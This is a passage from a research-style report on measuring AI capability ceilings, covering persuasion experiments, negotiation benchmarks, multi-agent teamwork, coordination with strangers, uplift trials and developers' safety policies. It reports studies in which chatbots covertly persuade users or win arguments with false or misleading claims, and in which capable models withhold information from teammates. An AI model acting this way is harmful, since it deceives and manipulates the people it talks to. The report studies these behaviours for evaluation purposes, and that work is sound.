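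*Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conversations in which AI tried to reduce belief in conspiracy theories, complicates this explanation. Telling the AI to be concise roughly halved the length of its replies without detectably reducing their effect, but stopping it from using facts did reduce the effect. This is compatible with the result from Hackenburg and colleagues if a model can drop half its words and keep its best evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues cut messages by about 80%, which probably left much less room for evidence.

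Limits on speed and length are conditions of the task, like the rule about who makes the first offer in a negotiation. A website with a long chat window favours the AI, and a service that limits messages to 50 words may remove its lead over the best-prepared people. The experiment covered only text, so its results don't cover persuasion on the phone or at someone's front door. The chat software also prevented people from pasting prepared answers or typing while they waited for a reply, which may have slowed the human persuaders.

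Even the slowed AI may not have reached its ceiling. Every model in the policy experiments was instructed to persuade by providing information, a strategy that works best with plenty of space. A different strategy might do better in only 50 words, but the experiment didn't include a search for one.

### What better elicitation adds

The information strategy came from an earlier, larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In three experiments with 76,977 people in the UK, 19 models argued about 707 political issues. The models are now old, but the study is still unusually informative about elicitation because it varied prompts, training and personal information separately. The table gives the average gains on a 100-point scale.

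| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o with different training after the initial stage | 3.50 |
| A second model picks the best reply, with open models | 2.32 |
| A prompt to use facts and evidence instead of "Be as persuasive as you can" | 2.29 |
| Ten times more computing power in the model's initial training | 1.59 |
| A second model picks the best reply, with leading commercial models | 0.63 |
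| Information about the listener | 0.43 |

Repeated attempts are hard to use on a person who remembers the earlier ones, but using a second model to choose among drafted replies works much like them. The second model had learned from 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the listener saw only the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised a small open model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, enough to match or beat a version of GPT-4o.

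Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, prompt, training and personal information would have an effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average combination they had tested. Among people who initially disagreed, the estimates were 26.5 and 15.2. An evaluator who had tried only one ordinary setup could therefore have missed more than a third of the available effect. About 30% of the persuasive combinations' claims were false or misleading enough to fail the fact-check, compared with 16% on average.

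The small gain from personal information is evidence on a question raised earlier in this report, whether a system does much better when it can see what it faces before choosing a plan. If different people needed very different arguments, knowing about the listener should have helped a lot, but no method of personalisation in the study added more than one point. Other information, such as years of private messages, might help more, but the evidence so far suggests that one good general strategy gives most of the benefit.

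### Why the best human doesn't mark the limit

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each human persuader in their first two experiments, and none of the 318 estimates was higher than the AI's average. The highest, for a coached debater, was 9.9 points, 4.0 points below the AI. So there probably weren't a few people within the human averages who could beat the AI under the same conditions.

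Comparing an AI with human persuaders gives only weak evidence of the most that AI can achieve, because an AI that beats every human might still be far from its own best. Stronger models have come out since these experiments, and the 2025 results show that training and prompting can change a model's effect by several points.

Whether an AI is "better than humans" also depends on which humans it is compared with and what medium they used, so any such result needs a description of both. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with campaign videos lasting 30 to 60 seconds, in an experiment with 5,267 people and three political issues. The chatbot did no better than the videos, but it was an older model, so the result doesn't contradict the newer experiments.

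Researchers could look for a maximum more directly if they could test many strategies on the same listener. That was possible with a frozen copy of KataGo, but hearing one argument about housing policy can affect how a person responds to the next. Researchers therefore have to compare strategies across different people. They can find the strategy with the best average effect, but not the best possible result for any one person.

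The rating scale can also hide further gains. Someone who starts at 90 out of 100 can rise by only 10 points. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people who started with relatively low agreement and 3.7 among those who started with relatively high agreement. The difference may partly be because the second group had less room to rise.

### Eight weeks of hints

All these experiments paid people to sit through an argument. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) instead let participants choose most of the topics themselves. The researchers built a general-purpose chatbot, gave people four weeks to get used to it, and then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot secretly argued against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment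 from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

Eight weeks of hints changed support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, and the open conversation changed it by 21. The 1-point change was too small to distinguish from zero, though a more sensitive three-question scale detected a slight effect. These percentage points measure the share of people who would switch sides, so they aren't directly comparable with the 13.9 points in the expert experiments. On the three-question scale, which runs from 1 to 5, the open conversation moved people by 0.49, or roughly 12 points out of 100. The two studies therefore found fairly similar effects from open conversation.

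Most of the difference between hints and open argument comes from two causes, which a short calculation can separate. The covert instruction shifted attitudes by an average of 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's views vary). But it increased the share of people who heard the intended argument by only 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by that share gives the effect on people who heard the argument because of the instruction:

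0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

The open conversation shifted attitudes by 0.36, about five times as much. Low exposure therefore roughly halved the covert effect. The rest of the tenfold gap came from a weaker effect on people who did hear the argument.

The hints were brief, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Their effect also had more time to fade, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately. Among people who could have heard a hint in the last day before the final survey, the estimated effect of hearing one was 0.14. These people weren't a random group, so the estimate is only suggestive, but it fits the rapid fading in the expert experiments.

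The result is not a ceiling for covert persuasion, because Velez and colleagues told the chatbot to mention basic income at most once in a relevant session and to avoid arousing suspicion. A company could push harder or train a model for the purpose. But even with these restrained hints, users in the covert group were more likely to find the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it. They didn't use it less during the experiment, but they were paid for at least ten conversations a week. With ordinary customers, more forceful instructions could increase the effect of each conversation but reduce the number of conversations.

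### People who never start the conversation

The 21-point average among volunteers can mislead because the effect on the whole public also depends on how many people talk to the persuader. If 5% of the public had the open conversation and responded like the volunteers, overall support would move by 0.05 × 21 ≈ 1 point, about as much as the eight weeks of hints moved it.

People who are willing to listen may also be unusual. Velez and colleagues point out that people who raise politics with a chatbot are probably the most politically engaged, and such people tend to be the hardest to persuade. Only about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting, even though midterm elections were approaching. In the expert experiments, the AI's lead was similar in participants' first sessions and held in 45 of 49 subgroups. This suggests that differences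 among volunteers had little effect on the lead, but the experiments did not include people who would never have volunteered.

Attrition, the loss of participants during a study, raises a similar problem. In the expert experiments, 3.5% to 5.0% of people who had met a partner left before giving a final answer. That is too few to explain the AI's lead, but participants were paid. A street fundraiser loses far more listeners, and researchers who excluded them would measure only how well the fundraiser does with people who stop.

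Researchers making a claim about a whole population should count everyone the persuader tries to reach, including those who ignore it. The effect of a full conversation is more relevant for a person who already confides in a chatbot every evening.

Among the people who do listen, an average effect of 14 points could mean that everyone moved by 14, or that 28% of people moved by 50 and the rest didn't move. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, found a wide spread in how often people chose the answer Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for, which could be correct or incorrect, on a ten-question quiz. Some chose it on one question and others on all ten. Part of this spread reflects what people already knew and which answers Claude had to defend, so it doesn't directly measure gullibility.

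### When someone argues back

Each participant in the expert experiments heard from only one persuader on an issue, whereas voters and customers usually hear from several. If opposing effects simply cancelled out, an AI model arguing for a policy and an elite debater arguing against it would leave the listener about 6 points closer to the AI's side. Two equally good models on opposite sides would leave the listener where they began. These are only illustrations, because the effects may not cancel so neatly. A listener who has heard a strong reply might dismiss every later claim, or might trust whoever spoke last.

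A second persuader could also challenge the AI's claims. Results with the slowed-down AI suggest that persuasion depends heavily on the number of claims, and people were poor at spotting false ones. In the expert experiments, the share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation with participants' sense that their partner had lied. A rival who checked the claims might help listeners notice the false ones. To estimate what an AI persuader could achieve in an election campaign, researchers would need to randomise the opposition as well as the persuader.

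### Do people become wary?

In the quiz, Claude began about 13 points ahead of human persuaders who were paid for success. Its lead shrank by about 1 point with each question, which would leave roughly 4 points by the tenth. Human persuaders showed no such decline, and Claude's was clear only when it argued for wrong answers. After people remained confident in the right answer despite Claude's arguments, their later agreement with Claude fell from 72.6% to 60.5%.

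Liu and colleagues suggest that people had learned to discount an unreliable adviser. Claude was still harmful overall, since people answered about 30% of the questions wrong when working alone and 45% wrong when Claude argued for the wrong answer. But a one-question test would have overstated Claude's advantage in a longer relationship.

Warnings may have a similar effect without the bad experience. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) gave some participants a short warning that people can instruct AI models to persuade and that the models may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning reduced attitude change by about 48%, even though the model and its prompt stayed the same.

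But the evidence on warnings is mixed. In *Just the Facts*, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them didn't detectably weaken its effect on conspiracy beliefs. The estimated probability that at least half of the effect survived was 97% or more. Orchinik and Rand had cautioned that warnings might work differently for factual beliefs. A person may discount a one-sided case about housing policy yet still accept specific evidence that a conspiracy theory is wrong.

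People can learn from experience only if they notice what happened. In the office market described earlier, the same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus represented the seller and $38 for it when Haiku did. Yet participants rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 was neutral. Anthropic concluded that people with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. Quiz takers could sometimes recognise a wrong answer, but a seller rarely finds out what a better negotiator would have obtained. People may therefore be slow to become wary in the situations where wariness would help them most.

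### Bargaining with six kinds of counterpart

In negotiations, researchers can control the other side more tightly than they can control a human listener. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 AI agents by having them bargain over a price with simulated buyers and sellers. Formulas determined each counterpart's offers from its secret price limit, urgency and attitude, and a language model only put the decisions into words. Four of the six kinds of counterpart differed in how strongly they reacted to the agent's behaviour and in whether their wording revealed their attitude. The fifth behaved erratically, and the sixth used pressure and hardball tactics.

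Every agent faced the same 1,800 negotiations. In a third of them, no price was acceptable to both sides, so the right result was no deal. In the rest, the agent's score was the share of the available gain it won, or zero if the two sides failed to agree. For example, if a seller would accept $50 and a buyer would pay $70, there is $20 to divide, and a buyer who pays $58 wins 60% of it.

Because the researchers knew the formulas, they could also calculate a nearly optimal strategy by working backwards from the final round. The last column compares each agent with that strategy.

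| Agent | Deals reached when possible | Share of the gain | Percentage of the near-optimal result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69% | 76% |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 69% | 77% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 61% | 67% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52% | 57% |
| Simple rule that concedes 30% each time | 99.9% | 39% | 43% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 19% | 22% |

Counting deals alone would have put Doubao first and made the simple rule look excellent. The near-optimal result approximates the most any agent could achieve with this mix of counterparts. No persuasion experiment has a comparable estimate for its human listeners. This limit is a population value that doesn't depend on how well anyone elicited the agents' abilities. Agents may fall short of it because of weak elicitation or a real lack of skill.

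The results by counterpart suggest that some of the gap came from how agents reacted to tone. All 13 agents won less when the counterpart's wording revealed its attitude, although that information should have helped them. The loss ranged from 0.9 to 6.3 percentage points of the available gain. According to Zhang and colleagues, friendly language led agents to concede too much, and pressure made their bargaining brittle. Most agents did worst against the hardball counterpart. A scaffold that passed on only the offer from each message might recover some of the loss, but the experiment didn't test this because it gave every agent the same basic setup.

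The simulated counterparts can't talk to each other about past deals, hold a grudge or learn from earlier negotiations. Replacing the invented prices with real product prices from Amazon left the ranking of 11 models largely unchanged, but the counterparts still followed the same formulas. The near-optimal result is a limit for bargaining with those formulas, and real sellers may be easier or harder to beat.

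Letting agents bargain with one another brings in more varied tactics. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) asked 253 people to write instructions for negotiating agents, then ran about 120,000 negotiations, pairing every agent with every other. All the agents used GPT-4o-mini, so the differences came from the instructions and the opponents. Agents with warm instructions reached more deals but won less per deal, while those with dominant instructions won more per deal. The better style therefore depends partly on how readily the other side walks away.

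Competition from third parties can make even a well-trained negotiator fail. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) describes an agent that had learned to bargain in isolated pairs. When rival agents competed for the same scarce customers, the share of customers it reached a deal with collapsed. An agent of the same design that had trained among rivals avoided this collapse, but it failed because the information it received in a tournament didn't match what it had seen in training.

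## How much do partners, teams and users change what a system can achieve?

Partners who share a system's goal can lower its results as well as raise them. Two coding agents may overwrite each other's work, and a person may ignore a correct answer. If an evaluator controls every copy of a model in a team, the team works like a scaffold and belongs in e. The choices of someone else's agent, or of a human user, belong in r.

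### When a team beats one agent

*Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compares single agents with four kinds of team. The researchers tested 260 configurations on six benchmarks with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, keeping the prompts, tools and computing budgets the same. In an independent team, the agents work separately and a final step joins their answers without comparing them. In a centralised team, one agent assigns and checks the work. In a decentralised team, the agents discuss the task with one another. A hybrid team has a coordinator and some direct discussion between agents.

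Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, the preprint of the same study, gave these average success rates for five of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (an analyst's research) | 35% | 63% (centralised) | 55% (independent) |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding facts across websites) | 32% | 35% (decentralised) | 21% (independent) |
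| WorkBench (office tasks) | 63% | 66% (decentralised) | 56% (independent) |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 52% | 51% (hybrid) | 44% (independent) |
| PlanCraft (making items in Minecraft) | 57% | 35% (hybrid) | 17% (independent) |

On the sixth benchmark, a set of command-line tasks called Terminal-Bench, independent agents roughly matched the single agent (35% against 34%), while centralised teams scored 28%.

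Teams did well on the finance tasks because the work divides easily. One agent can read the news about a merger while another reads the company's filings and a third looks at its operations. Making an item in Minecraft is a short sequence in which each step depends on the one before. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and made the item in three turns. A centralised team gave one agent the recipe and another the inventory, which every agent could already see, and used much of its budget on messages.

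The best predictor of whether a team would help was how well a single agent did. Once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time, adding agents rarely improved the result. This rule was right for 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark that Kim and colleagues used to check it. They treat it as a practical guide, not a law, and the small gain on WorkBench is an exception. The check used only 20 tasks per benchmark, so each success rate is uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way. The strongest models tested were from the GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 generation, and the threshold may be different for current models.

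### Paying for the extra agents

A team usually does more computing than a single agent, so a fair comparison has to give the single agent the same amount. Otherwise the team may win only because it made more attempts. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, calculates how many separate attempts a model could make for the price of one debate:

k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

Here K is the number of agents, T is the number of rounds, and r is the share of an attempt's tokens that the model writes rather than reads. The second term accounts for reading the other agents' answers from the previous round. If five agents debate for three rounds and r is 0.2, then k = 15 + 2 × 5 × 4 × 0.2 = 23. A fair comparison is therefore with 23 attempts by one agent, not one or five.

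Many published comparisons are less strict. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined nine studies and found 123 cases in which a team beat a single attempt and the study also reported a baseline of repeated attempts. In 53 of those cases, the team did no better than repeated attempts. In one of the studies, a single attempt was right 67.0% of the time and a debate among five agents was right 71.5% of the time. But a simple vote among the five agents' first answers, before any of them had read the others' arguments, was right 74.7% of the time, so the debate made the group less accurate. Six of the nine studies were designed to question the value of teams, so these figures don't show how often teams fail in general.

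If a team loses to a single agent that used less computation, the team clearly didn't help, but a team's win is evidence of good teamwork only if the single agent used at least as much computation. Kim and colleagues matched the budgets for reasoning tokens and the maximum number of steps, but teams took between 11 and 44 turns on average, while single agents took 7. Their evidence that teams are bad at Minecraft planning is therefore convincing, but some of the teams' gain in finance might come from the extra turns.

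There is also a theoretical reason to expect little from dividing up a question that one agent can read in full. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, express it as

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where Y is the correct answer, C is everything the single agent can read, M is the messages that a team passes along, and I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Agents write their messages from C, so the messages can't contain more information about the answer than C does. In experiments on questions that take several steps of reasoning, Tran and Kiela found that a single agent did best or tied for best at every thinking budget except the smallest. The inequality assumes that the agent makes full use of what it reads. Real models sometimes overlook facts in long or cluttered documents, and a team that divides the reading may then do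 better.

The best recent evidence for teams comes from tasks in which a program can score every attempt. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave agents 12 hours each on 12 such tasks, including formal proofs, fast code for graphics chips and attacks on a web browser. They compared 100 agents working alone with ten teams of ten, counting only the best result on each side. The teams won on 10 of the 12 tasks. The largest difference was on a difficult proof, where the best lone agent scored 19.0 out of 100 and the best team scored 54.8. On four tasks the researchers also tried a single team of 100, which lost to the ten small teams every time.

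A short formula explains most of this. If scores follow a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ, then

expected best of N attempts = μ + σ × a(N)

where a(N) is the expected largest of N draws from a standard bell curve. It is 0 for one draw, about 1.54 for 10 and about 2.51 for 100. On a task that involved classifying data, lone agents averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, so the expected best of 100 was 52.1 + 11.8 × 2.51 = 81.7. Teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5, so the expected best of ten teams was 79.0 + 8.5 × 1.54 = 92.1. The teams' higher average more than made up for having a tenth as many attempts. A team of 100 gets only one attempt and gains nothing from luck. The formula picked the right winner between lone agents and small teams on 9 of the 12 tasks, and did worst where scores were far from a bell curve.

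These results conflict less with those of Kim and colleagues than they first appear to. When Wang and colleagues repeated the test with a stronger model, teams gained less on the tasks that were easy for it, which fits the idea that teams help most when a single agent usually fails. But the two studies disagree about coordinators. Kim and colleagues found that a coordinator gave the best results in finance, while Wang and colleagues found that adding one made their teams worse. An evaluator looking for a ceiling should therefore try several team structures, as well as repeated attempts by one agent, and keep whichever does best on the same budget.

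### Half a maze each

Teams have more to gain when each agent knows something the others don't, but they also have to communicate well. In an experiment by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, five copies of a small, older model each saw part of the evidence for a multiple-choice question. The clues they all saw pointed to a wrong answer. After debating, the group was right 18% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing. A single copy that saw all the evidence was right 93% of the time. On 94% of the questions, at least one agent left out something that only it had seen.

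In *The Collaboration Gap* (2026, first released in November 2025), Davidson, Fourney and colleagues measured how much performance models lose when they have to communicate. They tested 32 models on six-by-six mazes. Each model first solved mazes alone with a complete map, then alone with two copies of the map that each hid about half of the squares and had to be combined. Finally, it worked with a copy of itself, and each copy saw only one of the two partial maps. The partners could write whatever they liked but had to agree on every move.

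The score was (a − b)/a, where a is the length of the shortest route and b is the distance left at the end. A pair scored 1 if it reached the goal and 0 if it made no progress.

Nearly every model did worse when paired with a copy of itself than alone, including many that solved almost every maze alone. Since a lone model with both maps had the same information as the pair, the extra loss must come from working together. Many failures had a simple cause, as when one copy of Grok 3 gave positions as row and then column, its partner read them as column and then row, and neither noticed. Small models trained to imitate larger ones had especially large losses.

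It also mattered who spoke first. The table gives the average scores for OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1 mini:

| First to write | Partner | Score |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | o3 | 0.88 |
| o3 | GPT-4.1 mini | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | o3 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 mini | 0.39 |

When o3 started, it described its whole map, explained its coordinates and asked for the missing squares. When GPT-4.1 mini started, it suggested a move without doing any of this, and o3 tended to copy that style and plan only a step or two ahead. Davidson and colleagues then let o3 write just the opening message before a second copy of GPT-4.1 mini took over. That message substantially raised the pair's score, even though o3 had seen only half the map and so couldn't have given away the route. GPT-4.1 mini could evidently handle much of the task once o3 had set up the conversation properly. An evaluator who had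 tested it only with a copy of itself would have attributed its low score to a lack of ability, when a poor opening message was partly responsible.

A stronger partner isn't always better, though. GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each did better with a copy of itself than with the other. All these models are now old, and current ones may no longer have the problem with coordinates.

Similar losses have appeared in software engineering. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) describes a test of more than 650 programming tasks in which two agents each add a feature to the same program and can message each other. The best agents lost nearly half their capability compared with one agent that wrote both features, and messaging made almost no difference. In one exchange, an agent warned that its partner's planned edit would conflict with its own, and the partner acknowledged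 the warning but made the edit anyway. Success kept falling as more agents joined, according to *CooperBench* (2026), the paper behind these results. The researchers chose tasks in which the two features were likely to clash, so the loss would probably be smaller on work that is easier to divide.

Poor teamwork can also reflect what models tend to do rather than what they can do. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* put models in groups and told them to maximise the group's revenue, with no penalty for helping one another. Groups of o3 earned 17% of the maximum possible revenue, while groups of the weaker o3-mini earned 50%. The researchers automated one side of the communication to tell whether a model couldn't use the information it received or wasn't sharing what it had. Several capable models withheld information although they gained nothing by it. A small reward for sharing helped those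 models, while step-by-step rules for communicating roughly doubled the results of models that lacked the skill. An evaluator estimating a ceiling should try both remedies, for the same reason that evaluators remove refusals before measuring a dangerous capability.

### Partners a system has never met

A copy of the same model is an unusual partner because it tends to make the same assumptions. Researchers have long used Hanabi, a cooperative card game, to study what happens without that advantage. Players see everyone's cards except their own, give one another a limited number of clues, and try to play the cards in order for a maximum score of 25. Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, recount that programs trained between 2019 and 2021 scored about 24 in two-player games with their own copies but did much worse with unfamiliar partners. Programs that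 practise together can develop a private code. For example, a clue about red cards might mean "throw away your oldest card", which an unfamiliar partner wouldn't know.

This led researchers to distinguish self-play, in which a program plays with copies of itself, from cross-play, in which it plays with separately trained programs. In zero-shot coordination, the partners first meet during the test, so they can't practise together. Their developers may agree beforehand on a general training method but not on how to play a particular game. One such method, other-play, discourages strategies that depend on arbitrary labels. If someone swapped the names of two colours throughout Hanabi, a program trained this way should play the same game with the names swapped.

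Language models can play Hanabi without any special training. Ramesh and colleagues tested 17 of them, and the best averaged about 15 points, compared with 18 to 23 for experienced people. When two different models played together, their score fell between what each got with its own copies, with no sign of the collapse seen in earlier programs. Elicitation also had a large effect. DeepSeek R1 had scored 6 in the two-player game on another benchmark, but it scored 14.2 when Ramesh and colleagues tested it with a simple prompt.

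Melting Pot, a collection of multi-player environments that DeepMind researchers released in 2021, made the choice of partners an explicit part of the test. The evaluator places the tested agents among a background population of agents they never met in training. Each test scenario fixes both the environment and the background population, and the score is the average reward of the tested agents alone. The tested agents may be an established majority joined by a few background agents, or a few newcomers joining an established background group.

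A small game shows how strongly the background population can affect the result. In Cat and Dog, which Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, used to test language models, Alice sees an animal and Bob has to name it. The pair earns 10 points if Bob is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. Alice can pay 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal, or she can signal for free by turning a light on or off. Nobody has told them what the light means. (Either player can also stop the game for a point or less.)

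Suppose that Bob always acts on the light, and that a share q of possible Bobs read it the way Alice intends. If she signals, the pair averages

10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 10

If she removes the wall, the pair gets 10 − 5 = 5 whoever Bob is. Signalling is therefore better only if q is above 0.75.

| Partners who read the light as Alice intends | Alice signals | Alice removes the wall |
|---|---|---|
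| 100% | 10 | 5 |
| 90% | 8 | 5 |
| 50% | 0 | 5 |
| None | −10 | 5 |

An agent that always signals looks twice as good as its rival when tested with copies that share its code, and far worse when tested with strangers. Alice's best-case value is 10 and her guaranteed value is 5. Her population value depends on q, which is determined by the evaluator's choice of partners and not by anything about Alice.

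In mixed pairs, leading models averaged well below the 5 points they could have guaranteed by removing the wall. Gemini 3 Pro scored well when paired with itself because it always used the light in the same way. In its written reasoning, it described its code as arbitrary, but it still signalled to unfamiliar partners. GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time. When the researchers told it that its partner was an identical copy, it removed the wall only about 5% of the time and turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so the signal carried no information. Two much smaller models usually removed the wall. Newer models don't show a clear trend. More reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 remove the wall more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2 had.

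Hanabi may be easier for mixed pairs because it is popular, and different models have probably been trained on the same advice about it. No such advice exists for the task involving a light bulb and a cat. If that explanation is right, a good result in a well-known game is weak evidence that an agent will cooperate well with strangers on an unfamiliar task.

Hayler and colleagues found a partial remedy. When they gave both players the same written principles for cooperating with strangers, the players consistently chose the wall and earned 5. But this changes the partner as well as the tested agent, so it mixes e and r. A company can add such principles to its own agent's prompt but can't make other companies do so, and an agent in Bob's position can't remove the wall itself. The evaluator should therefore also run the test with only one player given the principles.

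For an agent about to be released, a reasonable background population would include agents from several developers, in roughly the proportions that the agent will encounter in use. The evaluator should update this population as new models come out. Testing the agent only with copies of itself is appropriate if the company will control every agent in the system.

### With the AI and without it

Many systems work with a person more often than with another agent. Davidson and colleagues suggest that their finding about who speaks first is relevant to these systems, because the person usually writes the first message. A vague opening from a user could hold back a strong model, just as one from GPT-4.1 mini held back o3.

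Uplift studies measure how much better people do on average with an AI system than without it. Researchers can randomly assign people to the two conditions, as in the persuasion experiments, or randomly assign tasks so that each person does some with AI and some without.

METR used the latter design in a 2025 trial with 16 experienced programmers, who completed 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI tools. When they could, most chose a code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Asking users how much a system helped them is therefore a poor substitute for a control group.

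The tools in that trial are long out of date. In February 2026, METR reported early results from a follow-up, in which programmers from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, though both confidence intervals included zero. The follow-up had a serious selection problem. Many programmers held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, which probably removed some of those where AI would have helped most. METR concluded that the real benefit was likely larger than it had measured, and decided to change the study's design. The selection problem will probably get worse as AI becomes a normal part of work, because fewer people will agree to go without it.

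A slow result like the one in 2025 doesn't mean that the model couldn't write the code. The programmers accepted fewer than half of its suggestions and spent time checking and correcting them. Whether a model's ability reaches the final result depends on how well the user separates its good answers from its bad ones, which a simple calculation can show. Let the model be right with probability p and the user, working alone, with probability u. Let the user accept a right answer from the model with probability c and a wrong one with probability w, and otherwise fall back on their own answer. If the user's mistakes are unrelated to the model's, then

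P(right) = p(c + (1 − c)u) + (1 − p)(1 − w)u

Suppose the model is right 60% of the time and the user 40%. A user who can't tell good answers from bad, and accepts half of each, is right 50% of the time. That is better than working alone but worse than copying the model every time, so this user's result understates the model's ability. A careful user who accepts 95% of the right answers and only 20% of the wrong ones is right 71% of the time, which is better than either the model or the user alone. The same model therefore gives the first user an uplift of 10 points and the second an uplift of 31.

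Skill, trust and effort all affect c and w. An expert can recognise a wrong answer that a novice would accept. A user who distrusts AI rejects good answers along with bad ones, and one who trusts it completely gets only the model's 60%. Checking takes time, so a busy user may accept wrong answers they could have caught.

An uplift trial therefore estimates the uplift for a population of people like its participants, working as hard as they did. An employer needs this estimate to decide whether to buy a system for its staff. A developer worried about misuse needs participants at least as capable as a malicious user, and paid volunteers with a few hours of practice probably aren't. Such a trial should give participants training, time and a reward for success, and should report results separately for the most skilled. It should also test the model alone on the same tasks. If the model does better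 alone than with the participants, they aren't using all of its ability, and people who learn to use it well could soon achieve more than the trial found.

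## What must an evaluation report for its ceiling to be usable?

A model can score very differently when tested alone than when tested with hurried volunteers, and someone who sees only one score can't tell what conditions it depends on. A usable report therefore has to describe both the elicitation and others' choices. Current rules cover elicitation in some detail but mostly leave the evaluator to decide how to handle others' choices.

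### What current rules ask for

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers of the most advanced models a way to comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers may show compliance in other ways, and the Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin in August 2026.

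Developers that sign the Code agree to match the elicitation abilities of the misusers in each risk scenario. They also agree to match the way people will use the model, including the scaffolds and tools in planned products. The Code suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations and requires enough computing power for long and repeated runs. Engineers must check for software bugs and refusals that might lower the scores.

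The developer tells the EU's AI Office how it elicited the model and scored the tests, and supplies at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. When the developer decides whether a risk is acceptable, it has to add a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation, but the Code doesn't set its size.

Elsewhere, the Code's list of possible sources of risk includes some that depend on others' choices, such as the balance between attack and defence, the vulnerability of whatever the model might affect, and interactions with other AI systems. The Code also asks for tests whose results carry over to real conditions. But its elicitation rules don't require a test against a defender, a suspicious customer or a rival agent, so a developer could apparently follow them closely while testing on an undefended network.

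The Code shows that an opponent can be described precisely. Its rules on protecting models from theft define one class of attackers as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and no existing access to the target. An evaluator could describe a defending team in the same way, for example as three analysts on duty day and night who may disconnect any machine.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective July 2026) defines its weapons thresholds in terms of the kinds of people a model could help. One covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons. Another covers models that could give a well-funded team the expertise of a world-leading specialist. An evaluator can use these descriptions to work out whose effort to match,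 although Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which tests will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

In the policy, other people appear mainly as attackers who keep adapting to Anthropic's safeguards. The company plans to make its own testers better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes, which reward outsiders for reporting flaws. The testers would then serve as an upper bound on attackers' skill, and their performance could be measured against that of the participants. The weapons thresholds don't specify how suppliers, police or health authorities would respond to an attempt.

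In its 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI aimed to approximate what an attacker could get out of a model by testing a version that rarely refuses, with the best available scaffolds. In its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind aimed to give models the scaffolding that people would probably build for them. Neither standard covers how the targets behave. OpenAI's Critical threshold requires hardened targets but doesn't require anyone to be defending them (see the section on cyberattacks).

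In its checklist for elicitation experiments, the AI Security Institute asks researchers to establish a baseline, run a pilot study, keep training and test data separate, and report techniques that failed as well as those that worked. It also asks them to fix gross failures and try every prompting technique that might help. The institute models its elicitation effort on different types of malicious user, but its published summary doesn't cover how defenders or victims respond.

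### How far published tests lag behind

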